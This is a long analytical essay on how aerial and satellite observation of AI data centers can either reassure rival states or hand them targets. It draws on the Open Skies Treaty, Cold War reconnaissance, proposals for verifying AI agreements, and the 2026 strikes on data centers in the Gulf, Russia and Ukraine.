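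Photographs taken from a plane that spring showed 35 turbines on the site, but not how many were in use. The mayor of Memphis maintained that only 15 were. The law center then sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera, and the pictures, taken in April, showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

DeSmog says only that the thermal images suggested the turbines were operating. This caution is reasonable, because a turbine stays warm for a while after it shuts down and a single flight captures only one moment. But if the mayor was right, 18 turbines were hot for some other reason when the plane passed, which is hard to believe. The images could not show how much electricity each turbine was producing.

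On July 2, 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. Sources disagree about what the company had been allowed to run before then. Krawec writes that it was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and she calls the 35 a clear violation of them. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that none of the turbines had a permit until July. The law center gives the same account, and the January application would make little sense if the company already had permits. So none of the 35 turbines had a permit when the plane flew over.

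By then a new grid connection was supplying 150 megawatts, and the chamber had announced that removal of the temporary turbines would begin. A satellite picture from October 19 shows 12 turbines. Krawec concludes that the company was keeping to its limit. The count was below 15 that day, but the picture can't show what the turbines were emitting.

Much the same then happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for Colossus 2. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), state regulators wrote in July 2025 that they understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. On that reading the plant needed no air permit, so the public did not get the document that would normally have described it.

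Evan Simon, a reporter at the environmental news outlet Floodlight, used a rented thermal drone to observe the plant in early 2026. He told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that he spent months getting a drone license and practicing, and that a winter storm delayed the trip by about a week. Airspace limits kept the drone too low at a nearby park, so he flew it from the backyard of a resident who lived across the street from the plant. Three specialists, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, helped him interpret the images, and Floodlight reported that at least 15 turbines were running.

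Floodlight got the total from emails between the company's consultants and the state, which it obtained through public records requests. The emails confirmed that 27 turbines without permits stood on the site and that some had been running since at least November. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP alleged that the turbines had a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 per turbine. Though an allegation, this figure is a more direct indication of the plant's size than any heat image could give. By October the number of turbines had grown to 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

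On October 30 a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and let the case continue. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) notes that the company had already said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year. If it does, the permits will come long after the computers started running.

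### Open and closed countries

The public learned about the Memphis and Southaven turbines because American law gave several people a way to find out. A private group could hire a plane, and a reporter could fly a drone. State officials had to hand over their emails. Federal law let a civil rights organization sue over air pollution, and the court then made the dispute public. Together, these people produced a fairly detailed account of how a company got its electricity, though none of them were trying to measure its computing power.

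Foreign analysts have much less information about data centers in China or the Gulf. Krawec describes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as less transparent and thinks satellite images are particularly useful there. Company announcements are a poor substitute for permits. Khazna, for example, made premature claims about its data center in Ajman. Some official information is available, such as the occupancy rate that Epoch AI used in its estimate for Horinger, but Huawei's buildings there may be fuller or emptier than their neighbors.

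The gap also appears in chip counts. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It can trace another 1.12 million only as far as China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere, so China accounts for only part of the uncertainty.

A Chinese analyst can therefore learn a lot about an American campus from Beijing, as long as the records stay open. An American analyst can buy equally good satellite images of a Chinese campus, but may find no permit to check them against and is unlikely to be able to fly a drone over it. Intelligence agencies presumably narrow this gap by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders or stealing grid data. How much they narrow it is secret, and what they learn by these methods is hard to show to a skeptical public or the rival government.

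## The case that visibility reassures rivals

A government that can photograph its rival's campuses has less need to guess how many there are and how big they will be. Supporters of arms control have argued since the 1950s that guesses of this kind make states more dangerous to each other than they need to be. Their argument has four premises:

- Governments tend to overestimate what they cannot see.
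- Observation corrects the overestimate.
- A state that accepts observation shows that it is not preparing an attack.
- Observation makes surprise harder, so neither side needs to rush.

The United States and the Soviet Union tested all four premises during the Cold War, with planes and later satellites. The evidence supports some of them much better than others.

### Overestimates and corrections

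The best-known overestimate is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American officials believed that it was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States was. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after studying photographs from the new Corona satellites, they had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that reconnaissance satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of information about the other side.

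Governments sometimes underestimate a rival's weapons programs and sometimes overestimate them, and Iraq is an example of both. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear weapons program much larger than Western agencies had suspected. In 2003, the United States invaded to remove stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist.

Better information also reassures rivals only when the truth is less alarming than what they had guessed. Wasil and colleagues mention that the Open Nuclear Network, a private research group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. That discovery probably didn't reassure China's rivals.

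Evidence that a rival is weak can reassure the observer but endanger the rival. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a limited surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The attack looked feasible partly because those forces were so small. President Kennedy did not adopt the plan, but in October his administration announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear forces. Many historians count this exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

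There is decent evidence that observing data centers corrects exaggerations, such as Khazna's original opening date for its Ajman site. But an accurate picture of the rapid American buildup might worry Beijing more than a vague one.

### Eisenhower's offer and the 1992 treaty

Eisenhower made his Open Skies proposal at a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete plans of their military installations and let each other's planes photograph them. According to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, he wanted to reduce both sides' opportunity for a surprise attack. Khrushchev, then the Soviet party leader, told him the plan was a scheme for espionage, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

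Khrushchev's objection was reasonable. Soviet planners could already learn a lot about American bases and factories from newspapers and published maps, while American planners knew little about the Soviet interior. An equal number of flights would therefore have given the United States far more new target data. Similarly, public records already reveal so much about American data centers that satellite photographs add less to a Chinese analyst's knowledge of the United States than to an American analyst's knowledge of China.

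The United States soon began photographing Soviet territory without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the country from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, and a Corona satellite returned the program's first film that August.

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, writes that Bush wanted to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev meant what he said about openness. This time the allies of both sides took part, and Hungary and Canada held a trial flight in January 1990. The Treaty on Open Skies opened for signature in March 1992 and eventually had 34 members.

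Each member could make a set number of flights a year and had to accept the same number over its own territory. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France, Britain and four others had 12 each. NATO members agreed not to fly over each other and used most of their flights on Russia and Belarus.

The rules were designed to let observers see large military equipment but not its details. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, limited cameras to a resolution no better than 30 centimeters, thermal sensors to 50 centimeters and radar to three meters. Members could use only equipment that other members could also buy. The planes carried no weapons, could not intercept radio signals, and had to keep their sensors covered on the way to and from the observation area. Spitzer explains that at 30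 centimeters an analyst can find a tank but can't make out its antenna. Commercial satellite firms now offer anyone images of data centers at the same resolution.

The host country received the flight plan about 24 hours in advance, enough time to cover sensitive equipment. Its inspectors flew on the plane and checked the altitude, since flying lower would have produced sharper pictures. Both countries then got copies of the images, and any other member could order them.

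Members therefore knew where each picture came from and that nobody had altered it. Commercial satellite images lack this assurance, because one company takes and processes them without outside checks. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, predicted that governments would dismiss commercial images as "unofficial, doctored, biased". A government that disliked an estimate of its data centers could make the same complaint.

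### Whether consent signals restraint

Accepting flights in 1992 was some evidence of peaceful intentions because a state could refuse them, as the Soviet Union had in 1955. But that evidence was ambiguous. Russia did not ratify the treaty until 2001, partly because its military feared espionage and partly because President Yeltsin and the parliament were deadlocked. By then, Spitzer writes, Moscow had come to see the treaty as a cheap source of information. A state planning an attack might accept flights for the same reason.

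In September 2019 Russia refused to allow an American and Canadian Open Skies flight over a large military exercise. The Department of Defense objected in its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* that the treaty was meant to provide exactly this kind of transparency. The refusal gave other governments more to worry about, though it proved nothing about Russia's plans.

Governments cannot refuse to be photographed by satellites, so a photograph of a data center campus is no evidence of goodwill. A government that wanted to signal restraint would have to allow something it could refuse, such as visits to the computer halls or access to records of the computations its chips had run.

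### What the flights achieved

Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and May 2020, according to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2020). They had made over 400 trial flights before the treaty came into force. Some of these trial flights produced useful information about military equipment that Russia had moved east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area open to inspection under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

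Later flights helped monitor other agreements. Crews photographed sites where countries stored and destroyed chemical weapons, and observed Russian conventional forces after Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos (*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, 2020) that the United States had used the flights to preview inspection sites for nuclear treaties and to photograph Russia's test site at Novaya Zemlya. The United States also used images of railroads that are hard to capture in one satellite pass to understand how Russia might transport nuclear warheads.

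The flights mattered most to countries without spy satellites, such as the Baltic states. A single mission could photograph 30 to 50 military sites. Germany rented a Swedish plane for about 50,000 euros per flight, or 1,000 to 1,700 euros per site, not counting the German team's salaries. Spitzer calculates that this was cheaper than buying satellite images of the same places.

These are achievements in collecting information, but it's much harder to show that the flights made any government less afraid. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert whom Spitzer quotes, thought the treaty had always been more about symbolism than data. The flights also couldn't settle the worst disputes between the members. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it invited the other members to fly over the peninsula as part of missions over Russia. They refused because accepting would have implied that Crimea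 was Russian, so they no longer observed the naval base at Sevastopol.

### How the treaty broke down

The United States announced on May 21, 2020, that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect in November. Washington complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. Russia also banned flights within 10 kilometers of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent.

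The Kaliningrad dispute shows how differently two sides can judge the same restriction. Russia limited observation flights over the territory to 500 kilometers after a Polish plane flew back and forth over it in 2014. Moscow said that flight had disrupted the only international airport there, and claimed that 500 kilometers was enough to photograph up to 98% of Kaliningrad in one flight. Spitzer thinks covering that much would take rare weather, but that one flight in good conditions could cover most of the known military sites. When Russia allowed a longer flight in February 2020, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, replied that Russia still treated its obligations as optional.

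The other American complaint, made by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, was that Russia appeared to be using its flights to help it target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons. Khrushchev had earlier objected that such flights would give the United States target data.

The public evidence for Pompeo's claim was thin. In its statement, the Department of Defense said only that Russia "may use" the treaty for military targeting, and Ford said he was not free to give details. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had led the Navy program responsible for submarine missiles, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only a little to what Russia learned by other means. NATO disputed the claim that Russia's use of the images endangered American security, according to a *Defense News* report cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

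The claim could still be true despite the lack of public evidence. A photograph of a power station at 30-centimeter resolution would help someone plan an attack on it, and military staffs routinely plan attacks. American agencies had worried about this earlier, and the United States held up approval of Russia's new digital camera for eight months. Russia could make the same accusation. It pointed out that American crews over Russia did not film "only parks and beaches". *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal* notes that the United States had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

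Ford conceded that using the flights for targeting was "not a violation per se". That is debatable, because under the treaty the images "shall be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Targeting is not among the purposes in its preamble, which are openness, monitoring arms control agreements and preventing conflict. In practice the clause was unenforceable. Inspectors could watch a crew take and copy the pictures, but nobody could follow what the other country's analysts did with them afterward.

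American officials also argued that the treaty was out of date. Marshall Billingslea, the president's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial images that served the treaty's original purpose. Critics replied that this weakened the administration's complaint about targeting, because Russia hardly needed the flights to find targets if commercial satellites had replaced them. The critics had the stronger argument, though it offers little reassurance about data centers. The United States could end Russia's flights by leaving the treaty, but it has no comparable way to stop a rival from buying pictures of Abilene or Memphis from a foreign company.

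Russia left the treaty in 2021 because of the American exit and concerns about the handling of data, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, an entry on the Indian reference site GKToday. Sharing had made the images trustworthy, but Moscow now feared that NATO countries would keep flying over Russia and share their images with Washington, while Russian planes could no longer fly over the United States.

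### The promise not to hide from satellites

Satellites played a more lasting role in arms control than planes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, so both agreements relied on national technical means, including satellites, for verification.

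Three clauses in each agreement made this possible. The first allowed each side to use its national technical means in ways consistent with international law. The second banned interference with the other side's technical means, which in practice protected its satellites. The third banned deliberate concealment that would prevent the other side from checking compliance, but it did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

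The agreements did not define national technical means. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, describe the omission as intentional, because it gave both sides some flexibility in their methods. It also spared them from discussing secret satellites in public. Later treaties added measures to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side could ask the other to display its mobile missile launchers in the open for counting.

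The last treaty in this line was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired on February 5, 2026. It was already providing much less information by then, because inspections had stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Its expiry ended the limits on deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, along with the remaining legal duty to exchange data. It also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites that monitored those forces and on hiding the forces from them. Both countries can still monitor each other by satellite, but they now have fewer legal obligations not to obstruct it.

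These treaties never covered data centers, and China was not a party to any of them. An AI agreement could borrow the clauses, and Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments similar to those of START. The exception for existing practices would be important because a data hall's ordinary roof would probably not count as deliberate concealment, although a decoy roof over the cooling equipment might. The agreement would have to specify which features of a campus must remain visible.

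### Do satellites make wars less likely?

In *Spying from Space*, the political scientists Early and Gartzke (2021) tested the idea statistically, using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They examined whether having reconnaissance satellites affected a pair's chances of becoming involved in a military dispute with high casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they say the finding holds after accounting for military and economic power, distance, alliances and rivalries.

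Early and Gartzke start from the fact that satellites spy openly. A country can arrest a spy or fix the weakness a hacker used, but it can't easily stop a satellite, so satellites remain useful even though everyone knows about them. An attacker therefore knows that its target will probably see troops gathering, which makes surprise unlikely. The target also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Early and Gartzke accept that satellites also help an attacker, but they argue that because both sides know about this advantage, it usually leads to concessions rather than war.

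The result is a correlation, and it is hard to say how much of it the satellites caused. Only a few states had reconnaissance satellites in that period. Most were rich, and several had nuclear weapons, which are an obvious alternative explanation for why nobody fought a large war with them. The study also covers only about a decade in which good commercial images were widely available, so it provides less evidence about the images outsiders use to study data centers.

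Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a harder test. In January 2022 Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had exposed the Russian buildup, and that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. They did not rule out an invasion, and they warned that satellites can show what an army is doing but not why. The images did not prevent the war, and Russia invaded about six weeks later. Gartzke and Early have since argued, perhaps rightly, that satellites still make aggression less useful because Ukrainian soldiers know where Russia is preparing to strike.

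Satellites made a surprise attack easier in the 1991 Gulf War because the defender had no access to them. Iraq had been buying French satellite images before it invaded Kuwait, but France then refused to sell it more. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* describes the result as a temporary American monopoly, which revealed a great deal about Iraqi forces and helped the United States win. American and allied commanders moved a large force far to the west without the Iraqis realizing, then attacked from there.

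It is also unclear how far the argument about surprise applies to data centers. An invading army has to gather where satellites can see it, often for weeks, but an attack on a data center might need only a few missiles or drones, or no visible forces at all if the attackers were hackers. Photographs of the data center itself would not warn its owner of an attack.

Observation does more to prevent a different kind of surprise, the sudden appearance of a rival with far more computing power. Because construction is slow and mostly visible, a government that checks regularly should learn of a new gigawatt campus long before it opens. It would get much less warning if the rival put better chips in an existing building or found a more efficient way to train models.

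### Checking an AI agreement from above

Governments could get more reassurance from photographs if they had agreed on a limit, because each side would then know what to look for. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Five need no cooperation from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs records and payment tracking. The others require inspectors or special chip features.

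Remote sensing would be used to find data centers that a country had not declared and to check those that it had. The second use has a good precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs and already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits.

Suppose two countries agreed to limit each campus to 1,000 megawatts of IT power, and analysts estimated one campus to be at the limit. With Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.4, the true figure would lie between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts roughly 80% of the time. Photographs could expose a campus with three times the permitted power, but they could not settle a dispute about an extra 20%. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring each side to declare its chips and cooling equipment, which inspectors could then check on site.

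Wasil and colleagues don't expect remote sensing to be enough even for finding sites. A country might build underground, disguise a data center as another energy-intensive facility or spread the chips over many small buildings. They recommend combining several methods so that one can detect what another misses. Detecting a banned training run at a declared site would be harder, and they think even inspectors would probably need chips that keep some record of their activity.

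*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also treats overhead observation as one source of evidence among several. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about physical access. They write that many of the best technical solutions are not ready, but that inspections of data centers can often take their place. That makes the problem mostly political, since a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable buildings.

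The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues focuses mostly on what happens inside data centers. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or people such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Such a scheme would also need a way to find undeclared chips, and satellites could help with that.

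The Federation of American Scientists study similarly recommends using satellite images alongside other methods to check future AI agreements. All four proposals thus give the images a limited role. They can confirm that a declared campus is roughly the declared size and help find large undeclared ones, but checking what the computers are doing requires access that the host government can refuse. That access could also reveal more to an attacker than any image of the roof.

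## The case that visibility gives rivals a target list

Khrushchev and Pompeo both complained that Open Skies flights help an enemy choose targets, and the same complaint applies to satellite pictures of data centers. In 2026 Iran, Israel, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers, so there is now some evidence about what an attacker needs to know and how it finds out.

### What an attacker has to know

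Satellite photographs are very good at showing where a data center is, but they help less with the other kinds of target data.

| What the attacker asks | Other sources of an answer | What a photograph adds |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Announcements, permits, maps | Confirmation, and sometimes a site the owner never announced |
| Does it matter? | Ownership records, contracts, chip purchases | Rough size, but no owner or purpose |
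| When to strike? | Promised opening dates | Whether the building is a shell or already running |
| Did the strike work? | Outages, company statements | Damage to the building, but not to the data |

Some of these answers stay useful for much longer than others. A campus keeps its address for decades, but its importance can change in weeks, as it did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. The day of an attack matters little once a data center is finished, since the building stays where it is. Timing matters more during construction, and progress photographs are more useful to an attacker then, because an unfinished hall doesn't yet contain the servers that make up most of its eventual cost.

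The laws of war make it harder to justify attacking a data center. Kubo Mačák, an expert on those laws, says in Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an Armenian article about Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers, that the site must make an effective contribution to military action and its destruction must bring a definite military advantage. He says an attacker might have a case if it knew that the building stored military intelligence or powered military AI tools. A picture of the roof can't show whether the building is used for either purpose.

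### Why a campus is unlike a mobile missile

Mobile missiles are much harder for military planners to find. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq launched Scud missiles from trucks that came out of hiding, fired and drove away. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* counted 42 sightings by patrolling aircrews, only eight of which led to an attack. It could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

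Sensors have improved a great deal since then. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better satellites and faster data processing were making mobile nuclear forces easier to find. Even if they are right, a launcher photographed in the morning may be somewhere else by the afternoon, so an attacker has to keep tracking it down and hit it before it moves again.

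A rival needs only one good picture of a data center to target it, because the building can't move. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations makes this point about immobility in Stokel-Walker's article *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* report. Missile silos, the closest nuclear equivalent, can't move either, but engineers build them to withstand everything except a very close hit, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had hundreds. A gigawatt campus is an industrial building, and only a handful exist.

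A government can't undo this exposure by restricting pictures later. Once a rival has recorded a campus's position, it no longer needs the public map. Later restrictions could only withhold information about changes, such as a new hall or power plant.

### The attacks of 2026

Physical attacks on data centers were rare before 2026. War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) rated the risk as high "despite the lack of precedent", although Microsoft had reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile attack on Ukraine targeted a government data center.

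Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks that had begun in February. An AWS site in Bahrain was also damaged. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes the UAE strikes as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime, but says it is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. *Коли хмара стає мішенню. Майбутнє війни*, a Ukrainian translation of a National Interest article, attributes the Bahrain damage to a strike on a neighboring facility.

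Another Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, according to a Financial Times report cited by Georgia Tech. The Modern War Institute article by Vogt and Kollars adds that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai and that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. Israel and the United States meanwhile struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of which had links to the Revolutionary Guards. That count comes from Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit that tracks air strikes, and is cited in *كيف أصبحت مراكز البيانات ضحية للحرب؟*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

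In September AWS said it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept at two of its damaged facilities and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers that autumn. On September 23 a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's best-known internet company, and then one that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was building. The Yandex strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but they also held up payments and food deliveries.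 The Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that "two can play this game", according to a senior official familiar with the operation.

None of these sites was as large as Abilene or Colossus 2. The Yandex buildings are the most relevant to AI data centers because they housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace under sanctions.

### How the attackers chose

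There is no public evidence that Iran or Ukraine needed commercial satellite pictures to find these data centers. A Shahed drone normally flies to a position its crew enters before launch, so an address is enough. Yandex had publicized its own machines years earlier by entering three A100 supercomputers in TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers.

In the Gulf, ownership seems to have mattered more than appearance. The research firm DC Byte, cited by Al-Eqtisadiah, counts about 230 data centers built or under development in six Gulf states. Amazon fully owns only a few of them. Microsoft and Google usually rent space from local operators, which makes it harder to tell which buildings they use. Ed Galvin, DC Byte's founder, thinks the strikes on Amazon's sites were no coincidence, because an attacker could single them out more easily.

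A rough calculation supports him. If Amazon owned ten of the 230, two strikes on randomly chosen data centers would both hit Amazon's about once in 600 tries. The true probability is higher because some of the 230 don't exist yet, and nobody outside Iran knows what else the drones might have been aiming at. Still, chance is a poor explanation. A satellite picture would not have helped Iran tell an Amazon building from a rented one, because the roof looks the same whoever the tenant is.

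Iran may also have known little about what the buildings contained. The Revolutionary Guards claimed that the buildings supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities, but American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they get special authorization. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) quotes researchers at Just Security who did not know of any such authorization for the Gulf. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that AWS hosts Maven, the American targeting system, but does not say that it does so in the Emirates. Iran may have attacked the buildings simply because they belonged to Amazon.

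### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran did use an overhead view when it threatened a much larger AI site. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and several partners are developing in Abu Dhabi, is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. On April 3 Iran released a video that named it as a possible target. According to Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'*, the video zooms in on Google Maps to what looks like empty desert, then shows a simulated night-vision view with the supposed layout of the complex. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* reports that Iran threatened to attack if the United States went ahead with strikes on Iranian power plants or other critical systems.

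A later Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, says that the video included a map purporting to show the site and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location.

Finding the site would have taken little skill, although the caption implied that Iran had uncovered a secret. Google Maps often shows pictures that are several years old, so the desert may have looked empty only because the picture was taken before construction began. The planned campus covers 26 square kilometers. Krawec followed the much smaller Khazna site in Ajman with free Sentinel-2 images, and anyone who knew that a giant data center was being built outside Abu Dhabi could have looked for it in the same way. The video also doesn't show that Iran had detailed pictures of its own, because the night-vision view was a simulation.

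The Emirates have still reacted to the danger. Four of Reuters' sources said that by September officials were considering several smaller sites around the country instead of one enormous campus. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, sums up their reasoning: building a target that nobody can miss is a bad idea. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The review began soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors, about a month before the video, so the officials were probably responding to the missiles and drones rather than the map.

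The threats have continued. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN in November that new American strikes could lead Iran to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reports Rezaei's prediction that such attacks could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Rezaei was threatening to harm American investors, and for that purpose, who owns a data center matters more than what its computers are doing.

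### Pictures of American bases

There is stronger evidence that commercial images helped Iran attack American military bases. The best-known supplier, MizarVision, is a partly state-owned Chinese company in Hangzhou. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that MizarVision bought high-resolution images, some from Western companies, and used machine learning to recognize military equipment in them. The company ran no spy satellites. Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* says that the origin of its data is unclear, but that analysts think it also used tracking signals broadcast by aircraft and ships.

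MizarVision then published the results with labels marking aircraft, shelters, fuel stores, radars and troop concentrations, which spared users much of the interpretation. On April 5 ABC News reported that officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Revolutionary Guards were using this material to plan missile and drone strikes. UNITED24 Media's *China's AI satellites are helping Iran hunt US bases, intelligence warns* relays the report. The officials' assessment is plausible, but outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it or tell which strikes, if any, would have missed without the labels.

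MizarVision was one of the four organizations on which the State Department imposed sanctions on May 8. The department's announcement, the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), gives the three Chinese companies different roles:

- MizarVision published open-source images that detailed American military activity.
- The Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran.
- Chang Guang Satellite Technology photographed American and allied military facilities to meet Iranian requests, and had earlier supplied the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that Iran supports.

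The fourth target was the Iranian defense ministry's export center. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* expresses doubt that the measures will have much effect. Chang Guang's record supports that view, because the company had been under American sanctions since December 2023 and, according to the State Department, later photographed bases for Iran. Sanctions on Chinese companies also don't restrict images from Western satellites, although the American company Planet limited its own images of the region.

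The fact sheet doesn't mention data centers, and the case is a poor guide to them. Aircraft come and go, and crews can move a radar overnight, so an attacker gains a lot from a recent, fully labeled picture of them, but a data center will be in the same place next year.

### The satellite sold to Iran

Iran also acquired its own satellite in the deal the Financial Times uncovered in April 2026. The satellite, TEE-01B, photographed American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan before and after Iranian strikes in March, according to NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite Iran Used*. The Revolutionary Guards could therefore use it to plan attacks and assess the damage without asking a supplier for each picture.

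Accounts differ over who built the TEE-01B satellite. RedState's *New Report* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, names The Earth Eye, while CNBC names Chang Guang. Both companies may have played a part, since the satellite belonged to Chang Guang's Jilin-1 network and its prefix matches the State Department's abbreviation for The Earth Eye, TEE.

CNBC's December report added a connection to American chips. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* summarizes the evidence, which the private intelligence firm Tesari found in Chinese company filings and research papers. Chang Guang's scientists had trained an AI model called CGEarthEye on 16 Nvidia A800 chips to analyze pictures from Jilin-1. In a stock exchange filing, the company called its technology a critical part of "building a global database of key military targets". At a Senate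 hearing that week, Senator Jim Banks asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how the findings made him feel. "Terrible, sir," Huang replied. He said he didn't know how it had happened and promised to look into it.

The claim that Nvidia's chips helped Iran hit American bases goes further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* objects that CNBC never showed that the satellite used AI. CGEarthEye runs on computers on the ground, and buying a satellite doesn't mean getting the software too. Business Today reports that CNBC acknowledged it was unclear whether the model had processed the March pictures. Nobody knows when Chang Guang got the chips, and Nvidia could legally sell them to commercial customers in China for parts of 2022 and 2023.

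Monitoring large data centers would miss small training runs. Chang Guang trained its model on sixteen A800s, which fit into two ordinary servers, so no satellite could pick out the computers it used.

### What a picture adds to an address

An attacker could locate most large American data centers from permits and company announcements, so commercial photographs give little extra help in finding them. They help more in China, where public records are scarcer, but American planners have government satellites and would depend little on commercial images.

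A public database could be more useful to an attacker than a single photograph. Epoch AI's database combines each site's size, likely user and expected opening date, which would otherwise take weeks to collect. MizarVision similarly compiled information about military bases. A military staff with time and money could repeat Epoch AI's research, but a small group might not bother, or might get it wrong.

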